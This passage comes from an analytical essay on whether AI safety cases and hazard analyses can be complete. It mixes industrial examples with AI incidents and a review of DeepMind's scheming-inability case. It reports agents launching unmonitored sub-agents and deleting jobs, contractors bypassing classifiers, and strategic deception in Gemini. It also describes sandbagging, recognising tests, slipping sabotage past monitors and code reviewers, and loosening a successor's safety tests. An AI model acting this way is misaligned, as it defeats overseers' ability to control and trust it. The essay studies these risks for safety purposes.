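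The researchers also used the tool to analyse its own design. This could well catch mistakes in how the parts fit together, such as a gate that exports a result before the validator has finished. It is less likely to catch the kinds of hazard that the underlying models tend to miss, because the same models perform the analysis.

### Whether a finished STPA is complete

Mylius proposes building a safety case directly from an STPA. The case would claim that the company prevents each loss by preventing the hazards that lead to it, and would continue down through the control actions and loss scenarios to the evidence for each safeguard. He says this makes it possible to "build confidence that the safety case has not missed any causal factors". Spelled out, the reasoning would be something like this:

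1. The lists of losses and hazards are complete.
2. The control structure includes every controller, command and feedback path that matters.
3. Every unsafe control action is unsafe in one of the four ways.
4. For each command, the team has found everything important that could go wrong in each of the four ways, along with its causes.
5. So no major pathway is missing.

The losses are the easiest part to check because there are usually only a few. Anyone who might suffer one can read the list and object, provided someone consults them. All six losses in Mylius's study fall on the AI company, and he notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security. If a hostile government used the stolen code to build a dangerous model, the company's list would not include the harm to its victims.

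Identifying the hazards that lead to each loss is harder than identifying unsafe commands, because STPA has no prompts for finding hazards comparable to the four ways a command can be unsafe. A team will probably use an existing threat model, as Mylius did. Any hazard missing from that model may then be missing from the STPA too.

#### The control structure

The control structure may be the weakest premise for frontier AI, because a diagram normally shows how people think the system works, which may differ from how it works. Anthropic's February report did not consider its contractor platforms, although they were in use for the whole period the report covered. Anthropic says the discovery of this omission points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

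Some routes to a model are unintended. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, The Next Web reports. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without its blocking biological classifiers. An analyst could find a route like this by asking how someone might get around the official one, but a diagram of how contractors were supposed to connect would not show it.

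AI agents can also change the control structure while they work. thezvi describes another incident from the August report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran unmonitored and without asking for permission. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. The agent had become a controller of other agents, so an accurate diagram of the control structure could have become inaccurate within hours.

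A diagram still has a big advantage over a list of hazards because people outside the safety team can correct it. A manager who runs the contractor platforms might have no opinion on whether eight pathways to catastrophe are enough, but could see that the platforms are missing from a diagram of how traffic reaches the classifier. Mylius recommends sharing these diagrams with decision-makers who don't know the system well, though sharing them with people who do may be even more useful for completeness.

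#### The four ways

STPA comes closest to a proof in its claim that a command can be unsafe in only four ways. A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives either causes a hazard or doesn't. These two distinctions cover every case, and the timing and duration entries are just common ways for a command to cause a hazard.

The logic works only if "given, and causes a hazard" includes every other fault in a command, such as a classifier threshold set too high. The entry is then a small catch-all. It is more useful than most catch-alls because it covers a single command with a known purpose, but the team still has to work out what belongs in it.

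The four ways don't by themselves cover cases where a controller gives the right command at the right time but the system fails to carry it out. STPA leaves these to the fourth stage, in which analysts also look for reasons a command might not take effect. Such failures are easily confused with unsafe commands, as Mylius's table shows. It lists the failed memory reset under "not given", although the software did send the command, and it lists the auditor's mistaken approval as a problem with the request for an audit, although the request was correct and the fault was in the reply. No hazard is lost, since both items are on the list and Mylius analyses their causes. But a stricter team that kept each column to its literal meaning could leave both out, and would need to remember to add them in the fourth stage.

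#### The entries

Even a perfect set of STPA prompts doesn't tell a team what to write under each one. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to carry out STPA on automatic emergency braking in cars and on a system for managing electricity demand. They compared different ways of working with the model and of prompting it. Because the model was unreliable, its results could be inadequate without human help, but with careful design they might be better than those of human experts. ChatGPT prompts written specifically for STPA produced more pertinent results, although the model tended to be less comprehensive.

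Those results come from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence of how well today's models would do the task. But if the quality of an STPA depends so much on who or what fills it in, a reviewer can't infer from a full table that the entries cover the major hazards.

Causes are even more open-ended. "Not given" is one entry for the classifier command, but it could have a dozen causes, and the team has no rule for knowing when it has found them all. John Thomas, who co-wrote the Handbook, has proposed a more structured way of writing loss scenarios, which according to Mylius increases systematic coverage. This should help, though the team must still come up with answers to the more detailed prompts.

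Like a HAZOP worksheet, a completed STPA is good evidence that a team has considered the commands on its diagram, but much weaker evidence that the diagram and the team's list of hazards are complete.

### Cost and subjectivity

The most common practical objection is that STPA takes too much work. The control actions in Mylius's study are numbered up to at least 24, and each can be unsafe in four ways, which makes 96 entries. Checking each entry against all 18 hazards would take 1,728 judgements before anyone wrote a loss scenario, and this is for one agent doing one kind of job. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* refers to a research programme in which the cost of STPA, "not its value, is the binding constraint".

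Mylius replies that a team can start small by choosing the loss it worries about most and considering only the commands that might lead to it. A pilot at Google produced useful results with two engineers working part-time. The team can also reuse parts of the analysis for later products. He adds that resources should be proportional to the possible harm, which is a strong point when the harm is catastrophic.

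A team that starts small by examining only one loss can't claim completeness for the others. Mylius says that when threat modelling has already identified hazards of particular concern, companies should focus on preventing those rather than on achieving full coverage. That may be the best use of a small team's time, but it gives up the premise of completeness that a safety case needs. Even for a single loss, the team has to draw the whole control structure, so it saves work only in the later stages.

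Language models could reduce the work more. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* proposes using them to help engineers write unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. The number of entries grows fastest in these stages, so this could save a lot of work. Language models would help less with the control structure, where the most serious omissions may be, because a model can only put the contractor platforms on the diagram if someone has given it information about them.

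Critics may also object that STPA is subjective, because it relies on judgement and doesn't produce probabilities. Mylius answers that there is little data on catastrophic AI risks, so expert judgement may be the best method available, and that numerical methods can fail for events with no precedent. This is a good defence of not giving each hazard a probability, but it doesn't address the concern that the list may be incomplete because another team might have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards.

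STPA doesn't remove that kind of subjectivity, but it makes the judgements easier to find. Each loss scenario traces back through an unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer who disagrees with the result can see which choice led to it. For a developer with no structured method, Mylius suggests a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat model and compare the results with the company's existing list. They would record the time spent and any serious loss scenarios the existing list missed. If developers published the results, reviewers could use the number of serious omissions found to start judging how much STPA adds.

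## What hazard analyses in other industries have found and missed

Nobody knows what share of real hazards HAZOP, STPA or any similar method finds, because the total number of hazards is unknown for any system worth analysing. Researchers have instead given several teams the same plant and compared their results, or given analysts a system that had already failed and checked whether they found the cause.

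### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams analysed the same ammonia store in a European project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared their results. The teams came from a consultancy, a regulator, a university and four research institutes. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to unload. All the teams received the same documents, went on the same site visit and saw the answers to each other's questions. Each team then identified hazards in its own way, using HAZOP, checklists, diagrams resembling fault trees, or a combination.

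All seven teams found the most important hazardous events, although the scenarios they chose to analyse differed substantially in detail. This is encouraging for completeness claims because it suggests that competent people using different methods find much the same major hazards.

But the organisers had no complete list of hazards to check the teams against. They could only compare the teams with each other, so they would have missed any hazard that all seven overlooked. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against applying the result to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and ways to prevent them. A team can estimate the danger to the neighbours if it knows that a tank might burst, but it also needs to know the causes to prevent the burst.

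The teams disagreed much more about how likely the events were. They agreed on a common set of scenarios, taken from one team's list, and six of the seven teams estimated how often each would happen:

| Event | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 10-inch pipe breaks | Once in 50 million years | Once in 2,500 years |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 270 years |
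| The refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 100 million years | Once in a million years |
| One of the pressurised tanks ruptures | Once in 2 million years | Once in 77,000 years |

Much of this spread came from ordinary assumptions. For the 10-inch pipe, the length teams considered ranged from 10 to 900 metres. Two teams assumed the pipe was in use all year, and another assumed 20 hours a year.

The six teams agreed more closely on the ranking of the risks. All six rated a catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely event. The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide instead of estimating frequencies, and on that basis ranked the same rupture among the most likely events. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers isn't enough without judging how good each one is.

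### Agreement about names

Differences in how the teams defined the scenarios were the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk figures. For "rupture of the refrigerated tank", one team assumed that only the roof would rupture, while another allowed for ammonia spilling outside the surrounding concrete wall. The teams' estimates of how far a given concentration of ammonia would spread ranged from 250 metres to almost five kilometres.

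Anyone comparing the teams' lists would have counted this as an item all the teams agreed on. Lists of AI hazards are at least as vulnerable to this problem, because their entries, like Anthropic's eight pathways, are usually broader.

The teams also meant different things by terms for likelihood and severity, such as "likely event" and "catastrophic event", and several had no fixed categories that they used from one project to the next. Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" have the same problem if thezvi is right that the terms have no strict definitions.

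An earlier benchmark, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with eleven teams from 1988 to 1990, had gone worse. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, say that the final results differed very widely and that the organisers couldn't analyse the sources of the differences in enough detail. One obvious possible cause was how much effort the analysts put in. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the company Technica planned to analyse the installation twice with the same software, once quickly with the default settings and once with more manual work on the data.

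Pasman and Fabiano say in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments* that the spread was smaller in ASSURANCE but that its root causes remained. The teams' boundaries around the dangerous area differed by at least a factor of three in radius, and so by at least nine in area. Their estimates of the risk of killing many people at once differed by more than a factor of a hundred. Planners use these figures to decide how close to a plant people may live.

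Lauridsen and colleagues mention a still earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the error ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' answers. A reviewer who has only one team's analysis should therefore assume that another competent team might disagree with it by more than the stated uncertainty.

### Tests with a known answer

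Researchers can partly test how complete a hazard analysis is by using a system that has already failed. They give the design as it was before the failure to analysts who don't know what happened, then check whether the analysts' list of hazards includes the cause.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, compared FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees, STPA and other methods for use on the digital control systems of nuclear plants. It concluded that no single method, in its current form, could deal with all the hazards, and suggested combining two existing ones. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, then worked with the institute on HAZCADS, which combines STPA with fault trees. Its developers have tried it on real plant systems with known problems and compared the results with investigations of those problems. They report that HAZCADS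 has so far always found the root cause, along with many other ways the systems could have failed.

This is better evidence than agreement between teams, provided the analysts didn't already know the root cause. An analyst who has heard that a valve controller once failed will look hard at it. The *STPA Handbook* describes some comparisons with older methods in which nobody had told the analysts about an accident that had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. The Handbook also reports that STPA took much less time and money than the traditional methods.

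Those results come from people who developed and teach STPA, and researchers presented some of the results at MIT's own workshops on the method. Not all comparisons favour STPA so clearly. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results.

Even properly blind tests can't easily show that a method finds every hazard. A method that finds only half of all hazards has a one in sixteen chance of finding the known cause in all four of four independent tests, so a short run of successes can't rule out large gaps. The known causes are also unrepresentative because they have already led to trouble, and a rarer, more serious hazard may be harder to find. The many extra failure modes that a method produces could be real discoveries or events that would never happen,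 so a long list of them is little evidence of how many hazards are still missing.

### Google's pilot

Mylius reports that two Google engineers worked part-time for five months applying STPA to the reliability of Google's services, and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Mylius doesn't say whether the engineers knew about the incidents beforehand. If they did, the pilot shows that STPA can explain incidents Google had already had, which is easier than predicting them. Mylius also doesn't say how many major incidents there were in total, so we can't tell what share of them STPA would have helped prevent.

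*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes an incident involving a Google program that tracks how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the allowance of any service that uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a figure for a critical service's usage that was much too low. It calculated a smaller allowance, as designed, and waited several weeks so that someone could intervene. But nobody received a warning about the pending change, and the reduction caused a significant outage when it took effect.

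The program's designers had focused more on how it calculated and changed allowances than on where it got its information. Falzone and Sloss say that when engineers analysed it with STPA, the possibility of a wrong usage figure "quickly jumped out". This is plausible, since STPA requires analysts to examine feedback as well as commands. But the published example describes an outage that had already happened, so it illustrates the method without testing it.

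Their more useful evidence is that Google has since analysed some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. Each system took some weeks of engineers' time. They don't say how many later outages the analyses missed. Google could count these by checking each new outage in an analysed system against the scenarios on file. A Google presentation at SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, called STPA's output a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". Without such a count, that claim describes the method's aim rather than its measured performance.

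Results probably also depend on the analyst's skill. Google found that a two-day workshop gave engineers a good start but was too short to teach them to draw useful control structures. They had particular trouble choosing the right level of abstraction, and becoming skilled took time, practice and expert guidance. A developer that cites Google's success as evidence for its own analysis would need to show that its analysts have comparable skill.

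### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had either overflowed or leaked, and had most likely ignited on a very hot air duct in a bay by the right wing.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why this had been possible. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the danger to three design decisions. Engineers fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969, added another duct to it in 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in 1989. Together, these put fuel close to something that could ignite it.

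The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 that listed the fire hazard from the duct. But BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and this was one of them. The ministry's Nimrod team then had to resolve the unfinished entries, and it wrongly rated this one as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, didn't stop the process. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought it had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

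Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The assumption was also statistically unsound, because a design that causes a fatal fire about once every fifty years will more likely than not go thirty years without one.

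Someone had written down the hazard before this accident, so the failure was in dealing with it rather than in completeness in the narrow sense. A perfect method of hazard identification would not have saved the crew if the same people had rated its results in the same way. But an assumption of safety can also weaken the search for hazards, because a team that expects to find nothing serious has little reason to keep looking once it has filled in the form.

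Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind their authors to look for danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them. Changing the name might have had little effect anyway, since people can fill in a risk case as mechanically as a safety case.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers call the possibility that an analysis has left something out "completeness uncertainty". They distinguish it from parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a model, and from modelling uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right form. Lauridsen and colleagues tried to use these three categories for the ammonia store, but they could quantify only parameter uncertainty. The teams had modelled sets of events that only partly overlapped, so the organisers could address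 completeness only by listing the events and describing the differences.

The American nuclear regulator's guidance divides completeness uncertainty into what analysts know they have left out and what they don't know about. An operator whose risk model leaves out fires, for example, can use pessimistic assumptions to show that fires would make little difference, or it can avoid using the model for decisions that fires might affect. Neither option is available for hazards that nobody has thought of, so the regulator relies on safety margins and on defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that one unexpected failure doesn't cause a disaster. The calculated risk is therefore only one of the reasons for accepting a plant as safe.

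The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan exposed a gap in this approach. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the emergency generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose owners had prepared for about 6 metres. The water flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. Risk assessments in Japan had concentrated on failures inside the plant, such as broken pipes and pumps. Analysts had also usually considered one reactor at a time, which made it hard to predict what would happen when several needed the same staff and equipment at once.

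The plant had several layers of protection, but most of them needed electricity, and a single flood could cut off nearly all of it. Defence in depth protects well against unlisted hazards only if the layers don't fail for the same reason, and to check this, someone still has to think of that reason.

In 2008 the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that tsunami waves could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but it considered the estimate too speculative to act on and asked for further study. In the terms of the Rumsfeld matrix, the tsunami was an unknown known rather than an unknown unknown. A reviewer might have found it by asking the company's own tsunami specialists what they were working on.

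### What carries over to AI

The ammonia teams had several advantages that AI developers lack. Chemists know how ammonia behaves, the store stayed the same during the analysis, and some of the checklists summarised decades of accidents at similar plants. The teams may have found the same major events more because of these advantages than because of their methods. AI experts could also produce similar lists, but this might be because they had read the same papers. The coding-agent incidents described earlier included common failures that those papers had mostly missed.

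Other industries' safety records are also weak evidence for an AI safety case that uses only some of their practices. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who adopt the name "safety case" without the accompanying techniques lose the main reason for adopting it. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, with pre-release tests as only one step. Most proposed AI safety cases argue instead from tests on a finished model. The people writing them are in a position rather like that of the Nimrod team, who had to justify an aircraft that was already flying. If they find a serious hazard at that stage, the company may have to delay a product it has already paid for.

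Developers could at least measure their own methods better than these industries did. They could give several teams the same description of an AI system and have each team list the system's hazards independently, in enough detail to show whether entries with the same name describe the same hazard. A later section explains how to use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many hazards none of the teams found.

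AI companies could also run blind tests on past incidents. Anthropic, for example, discovered that its biological classifiers didn't cover contractor platforms. Before publishing this, it could have given outside analysts a description of its safeguards from before the discovery and counted how many noticed the gap. It is too late now, because the analysts may have read about the gap, and a language model helping them might have seen it in its training data. But companies could start with the incidents and near misses they haven't published.

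## Arguing from a capability that every pathway would need

The methods described so far all produce lists, and a list can have gaps. Some AI developers use an argument that seems to avoid this problem. They look for a capability that every pathway to severe harm would need, then test whether the model has it:

1. Every pathway from the model to severe harm needs capability C.
2. The model lacks C.
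3. So no pathway to severe harm is open.

If both premises are true, the conclusion covers every pathway, including those nobody has thought of. Turning off the gas supply to the hob had the same advantage.

But the first premise, that every pathway needs C, is itself a completeness claim, because a single pathway that does not need C would refute it. A team that finds that twenty pathways all need C has not shown that any other pathway does.

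The premise is easier to defend than a complete list in one respect, because a team could overlook a hundred pathways and still be right, as long as all hundred need C. Sometimes a team has reason to expect this without listing any pathways. A nuclear explosion requires fissile material whatever the design of the bomb, so guarding the material protects even against designs nobody has thought of yet. But this applies only to nuclear explosions, since someone could still use an ordinary bomb to spread radioactive waste.

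### DeepMind's scheming inability case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their top claim is that, in its internal deployment, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the RobotCorp case, examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

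Phuong and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. One is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. The other is stealth (the ability to get around oversight) at the level of the most skilled people. Because severe harm would require both, they only need to show that the model lacks one.

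The argument that scheming requires situational awareness relies on an appeal to expert consensus. A scheming model has to reason about who is watching it, which is hard if it knows nothing about its situation.

For stealth, they compare the model with an employee. As the reviewers reconstruct it, the comparison goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm to or through their company.
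2. The company will oversee AI agents at least as closely as it oversees people.
3. AI agents resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.
4. So an agent would need the stealth of the most skilled people.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises the argument more cautiously, stating that a model needs both capabilities to cause severe harm "via the three threats we expect to be important", which are sabotage of code, research and decisions. The premise therefore still depends on a list of threats, although it had seemed to make one unnecessary.

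### The tests and their results

Phuong and colleagues wrote eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In one awareness test, the agent's task calls for a long answer, but its settings severely limit how much it can write. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its settings. In one stealth test, the agent answers customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the agent has to work out when it can break the rules without being caught. Other stealth tests require the model to hide evidence of what it did or to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it.

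Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Its scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, and Google concluded that it did not reach the danger level. (The report gives the number of stealth tests as five in one place and four in another.)

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably do what the tests measure, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the capabilities that would matter in deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the same realisation, that the model can't finish its task without editing a configuration file, so a model could fail all nine because it is bad at using tools.

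Google has already used this argument to interpret bad behaviour. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this might affect users, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. If some pathway to severe harm needs neither capability, this reasoning doesn't show that severe harm is unlikely.

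### Doubts that DeepMind listed itself

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. Phuong and colleagues list several against their own argument, which makes it unusually easy to assess. Five of them concern the premise that a model would need top human-level stealth:

- The model might have some other superhuman ability, such as writing code that no reviewer can understand.
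- It might act too fast for people to intervene.
- It might have many more opportunities to cause harm than a person does, and so need less stealth for each one.
- Oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, especially if reviewers face huge volumes of AI-written code.
- The developer might have economic reasons not to provide strong oversight.

If any of these is true, a model with only modest stealth may have a pathway to severe harm. The other defeaters concern the tests. They might be too hard or too unlike real sabotage, there were few human results to compare with, and the model might have underperformed on purpose or recognised that it was being tested.

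Phuong and colleagues nevertheless expected their case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that the team neither estimated the risk from each defeater nor explained why that risk was acceptable. The objection is fair if DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it did or whether it intended the case only as research.

### The scope of the top claim

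The reviewers were also unsure what the top claim covers. The paper's text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, but the claim in its diagram is about severe harm of any kind. As the reviewers understand it, DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming.

The paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than a billion dollars in losses, more than a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They were also unsure whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. This makes a big difference to the hazards, because an agent that can change the code of Chrome or Android could affect billions of people directly, whereas one confined to a research laboratory would first have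 to get out of it.

Google's safety framework doesn't settle the question either. It assesses misuse, AI research and misalignment, but the reviewers point out that it omits combinations of these, as well as mistakes and structural risks.

### Pathways that need neither capability

To test the premise, the reviewers developed four pathways of their own and asked what a model would need to follow them. Two were precursor pathways, in which a model or the people who rely on it weaken the company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. The other two were harm-materialisation pathways, in which a model causes the severe harm directly.

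| Pathway | Example | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor: a misaligned model weakens safeguards | It loosens the scoring of a safety test that its successor will take | Probably needed | Generally not needed |
| Precursor: staff rely too much on AI | Engineers hand over most of their programming and stop understanding the result | Not needed | Not needed |
| Direct: a misaligned model acts by itself | It combines harmless-looking steps until it can switch off safety filters | Partly supplied by prompts and memory | Partly supplied by splitting up the steps |
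| Direct: an employee creates unsafe conditions | A researcher gives a test agent a privileged account and open internet access | Helpful | Helpful |

A company could suffer from over-reliance even if its model were perfectly aligned, and the employee pathway doesn't require misalignment either. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to live systems, and the agent changes some settings. The change passes automatic checks and a human review, but under normal variations in load it sets off a chain of failures for cloud customers such as airlines, payment companies and hospitals. The agent needs only the ability to write and modify code.

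The pathway in which a misaligned model weakens safeguards is harder for DeepMind to set aside, because even a narrow reading of the case covers it. The reviewers think the model wouldn't need stealth because it would write far more code than people could reliably check. They rate this pathway's plausibility as low to moderate, but rising. They didn't measure how much harmful code gets past Google's code reviewers, so the pathway is good reason to doubt the premise but doesn't prove it false.

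A different problem arises in the pathway where a misaligned model acts by itself, because the model may not need a capability that its surroundings supply. The reviewers' diagram of a deployed AI system has eleven components, including memory, tools and monitors, but DeepMind's tests cover only the language model. A prompt that describes the company's network gives the model information it would otherwise need situational awareness to discover. Software that breaks a job into small steps can make each step look innocent without the model planning it that way.

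The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that its model lacks both capabilities, not just one. This would help if some pathways need only stealth and others need only situational awareness. It wouldn't help with pathways that need neither, such as a careless employee giving an agent too much access.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers also looked for past events that contradict the comparison with employees, especially the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They give two main examples.

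On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The reviewers put the losses at an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, although the headline of the article they cite gives the possible cost as "up to £2.3bn".

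The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so it isn't a counterexample by their definition. The CrowdStrike outage does count if the estimate is roughly right. In both incidents, a single bad change got past the ordinary controls, and nobody was secretly working against their company.

DeepMind's best reply is that its case is about misaligned models, and these incidents were accidents, which the company's wider plan treats separately. A saboteur has to keep colleagues from noticing a pattern, but an engineer who makes an honest mistake has nothing to hide. The CrowdStrike outage may therefore be irrelevant to a claim about how hard it is for a model to scheme without being caught.

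This reply is partly right. If the premise concerns only deliberate harm, accidents can't refute it directly. But someone reviewing a software update usually can't see the motive behind it. If a faulty update gets through when an engineer writes it by mistake, the same update could get through when a misaligned model writes it on purpose. The model would need to avoid announcing its plan, but that takes far less than top human-level stealth. So the accidents are evidence against DeepMind's high threshold, though not against the weaker claim that a scheming model needs some stealth.

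The strength of this evidence depends on what happens after a reviewer catches a dangerous change. Suppose reviewers catch 99 in 100 such changes. If the company investigates and shuts the model down after the first catch, a model that lacks stealth has only a 1% chance of succeeding at sabotage. But models also make many honest errors, so a reviewer may reject the change and let the model continue. Over a hundred independent attempts, the same model would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous change through.

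Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, may be a better comparison. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, secretly built up enormous unauthorised positions. He deceived his employer deliberately, so DeepMind can't dismiss this as an honest mistake. But he did need stealth, and it is unclear whether his stealth was "top human-level", because the term has no precise definition. If it means "enough stealth to succeed", no example could refute the premise, and no test could show that a model lacks the capability.

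### The cost of narrowing the claim

If the case covered only misalignment, the accidents wouldn't undermine it, but its conclusion would be narrower. A decision-maker would need another argument to show that the model couldn't cause severe harm by mistake. The top claim as written doesn't indicate this, because "even if it was misaligned" suggests that the model is also safe if it is aligned.

Even a claim about misalignment alone may be too broad. DeepMind cites two sources on the need for situational awareness. The reviewers point out that one of them, a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also discusses misaligned models that don't need it. One kind exploits loopholes in its reward, and another pursues a wrong goal in new situations. Either kind could do damage openly, without recognizing that anyone would object.

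DeepMind could narrow the claim again, to harm through scheming. The premise would then be much easier to defend, because scheming is covert by definition and requires at least some stealth and some grasp of the model's own situation. But the conclusion would rule out only severe harm through scheming, so DeepMind would need further arguments for every other kind of misalignment.

### Limits on access

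A physical limit on access often makes a better C than a capability does. Suppose RobotCorp runs its coding agent on a computer with no network connection, and the agent's changes reach the robots only when an employee carries them over on a drive. Every pathway from the agent's code to an injured worker must then pass through that drive. An inspector could confirm this by examining the equipment and its connections, without having to think of possible attacks.

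This doesn't make the robots safe, because the employee still has to check what is on the drive and could miss something. The agent might also harm people in ways that don't involve the robots, such as persuading the employee to do something dangerous. But RobotCorp would have a small, known place to put its checks, and those checks would apply even to attacks nobody had imagined.

Strictly speaking, this is a safeguards argument, because the company withholds access from a model that might be capable of using it. People can also restore that access. The reviewers describe engineers who switch off confirmation prompts to save time, and staff who reuse live credentials in a test environment. A developer that relies on a limit therefore has to show that it is still in place. In several 2026 incidents, described in a later section, models got past limits that their developers were relying on.

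The limit may also make the model less useful. Many companies want a coding agent because it can install packages, run programs and edit shared files, and each of these permissions opens new pathways.

Google relies on necessary capabilities for other risks too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each critical capability level as the minimum a model would need to follow the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. The framework treats a model that reaches none of these levels as an acceptable risk because it should lack the required capabilities. This makes sense for the paths Google foresaw, but an unforeseen path might require less, so a model could cause severe harm while staying below every level. Google says it keeps looking for other domains of severe risk, but this would help only if Google found the path in time.

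### Training for the missing capabilities

The second premise, that the model lacks C, may also stop being true because the developer wants the model to have C. The reviewers note that an agent with more situational awareness can do more useful work by itself. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception requires understanding what other people believe, which also helps in ordinary conversation. DeepMind will therefore be trying to give its models many of the abilities that its safety case requires them to lack. It limited the case to immediate successors within four months but didn't tie this limit to anything measurable.

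Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many of the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro but was too inconsistent to reach the danger level, according to thezvi's account of Google's results in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

Other tests suggest that the awareness tests may miss a form of situational awareness that matters a great deal for scheming, which is the ability to recognise a test and act on that knowledge. A model could have this ability and still fail to notice a limit in its configuration file. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test, and typically behaved more safely when it did. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated auditor tried to provoke them. Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than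 Gemini 2.5 models.

A model with enough stealth could also fail the stealth tests on purpose, so a low score would be very weak evidence that the model lacks stealth.

Google has made some preparations for models that do have these capabilities. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* treated misalignment levels as exploratory and didn't use them to decide whether a risk was acceptable. The April 2026 version has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness that does count in this decision. A model needs only enough stealth to get around "basic oversight mechanisms" to reach this level, which seems much less than top human-level stealth. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, taking into account how the model tends to behave and how good the defences are.

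A safety case could also specify when it expires. The reviewers suggest that DeepMind say what observed behaviour would invalidate its argument. For example, the case could lapse when a model passes a set number of the tests. It could also lapse when the company gives its agents long-term memory, since an agent with memory could gradually gain knowledge of its situation that no single-session test would detect.

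## Searching a safety case for missing hazards and other doubts

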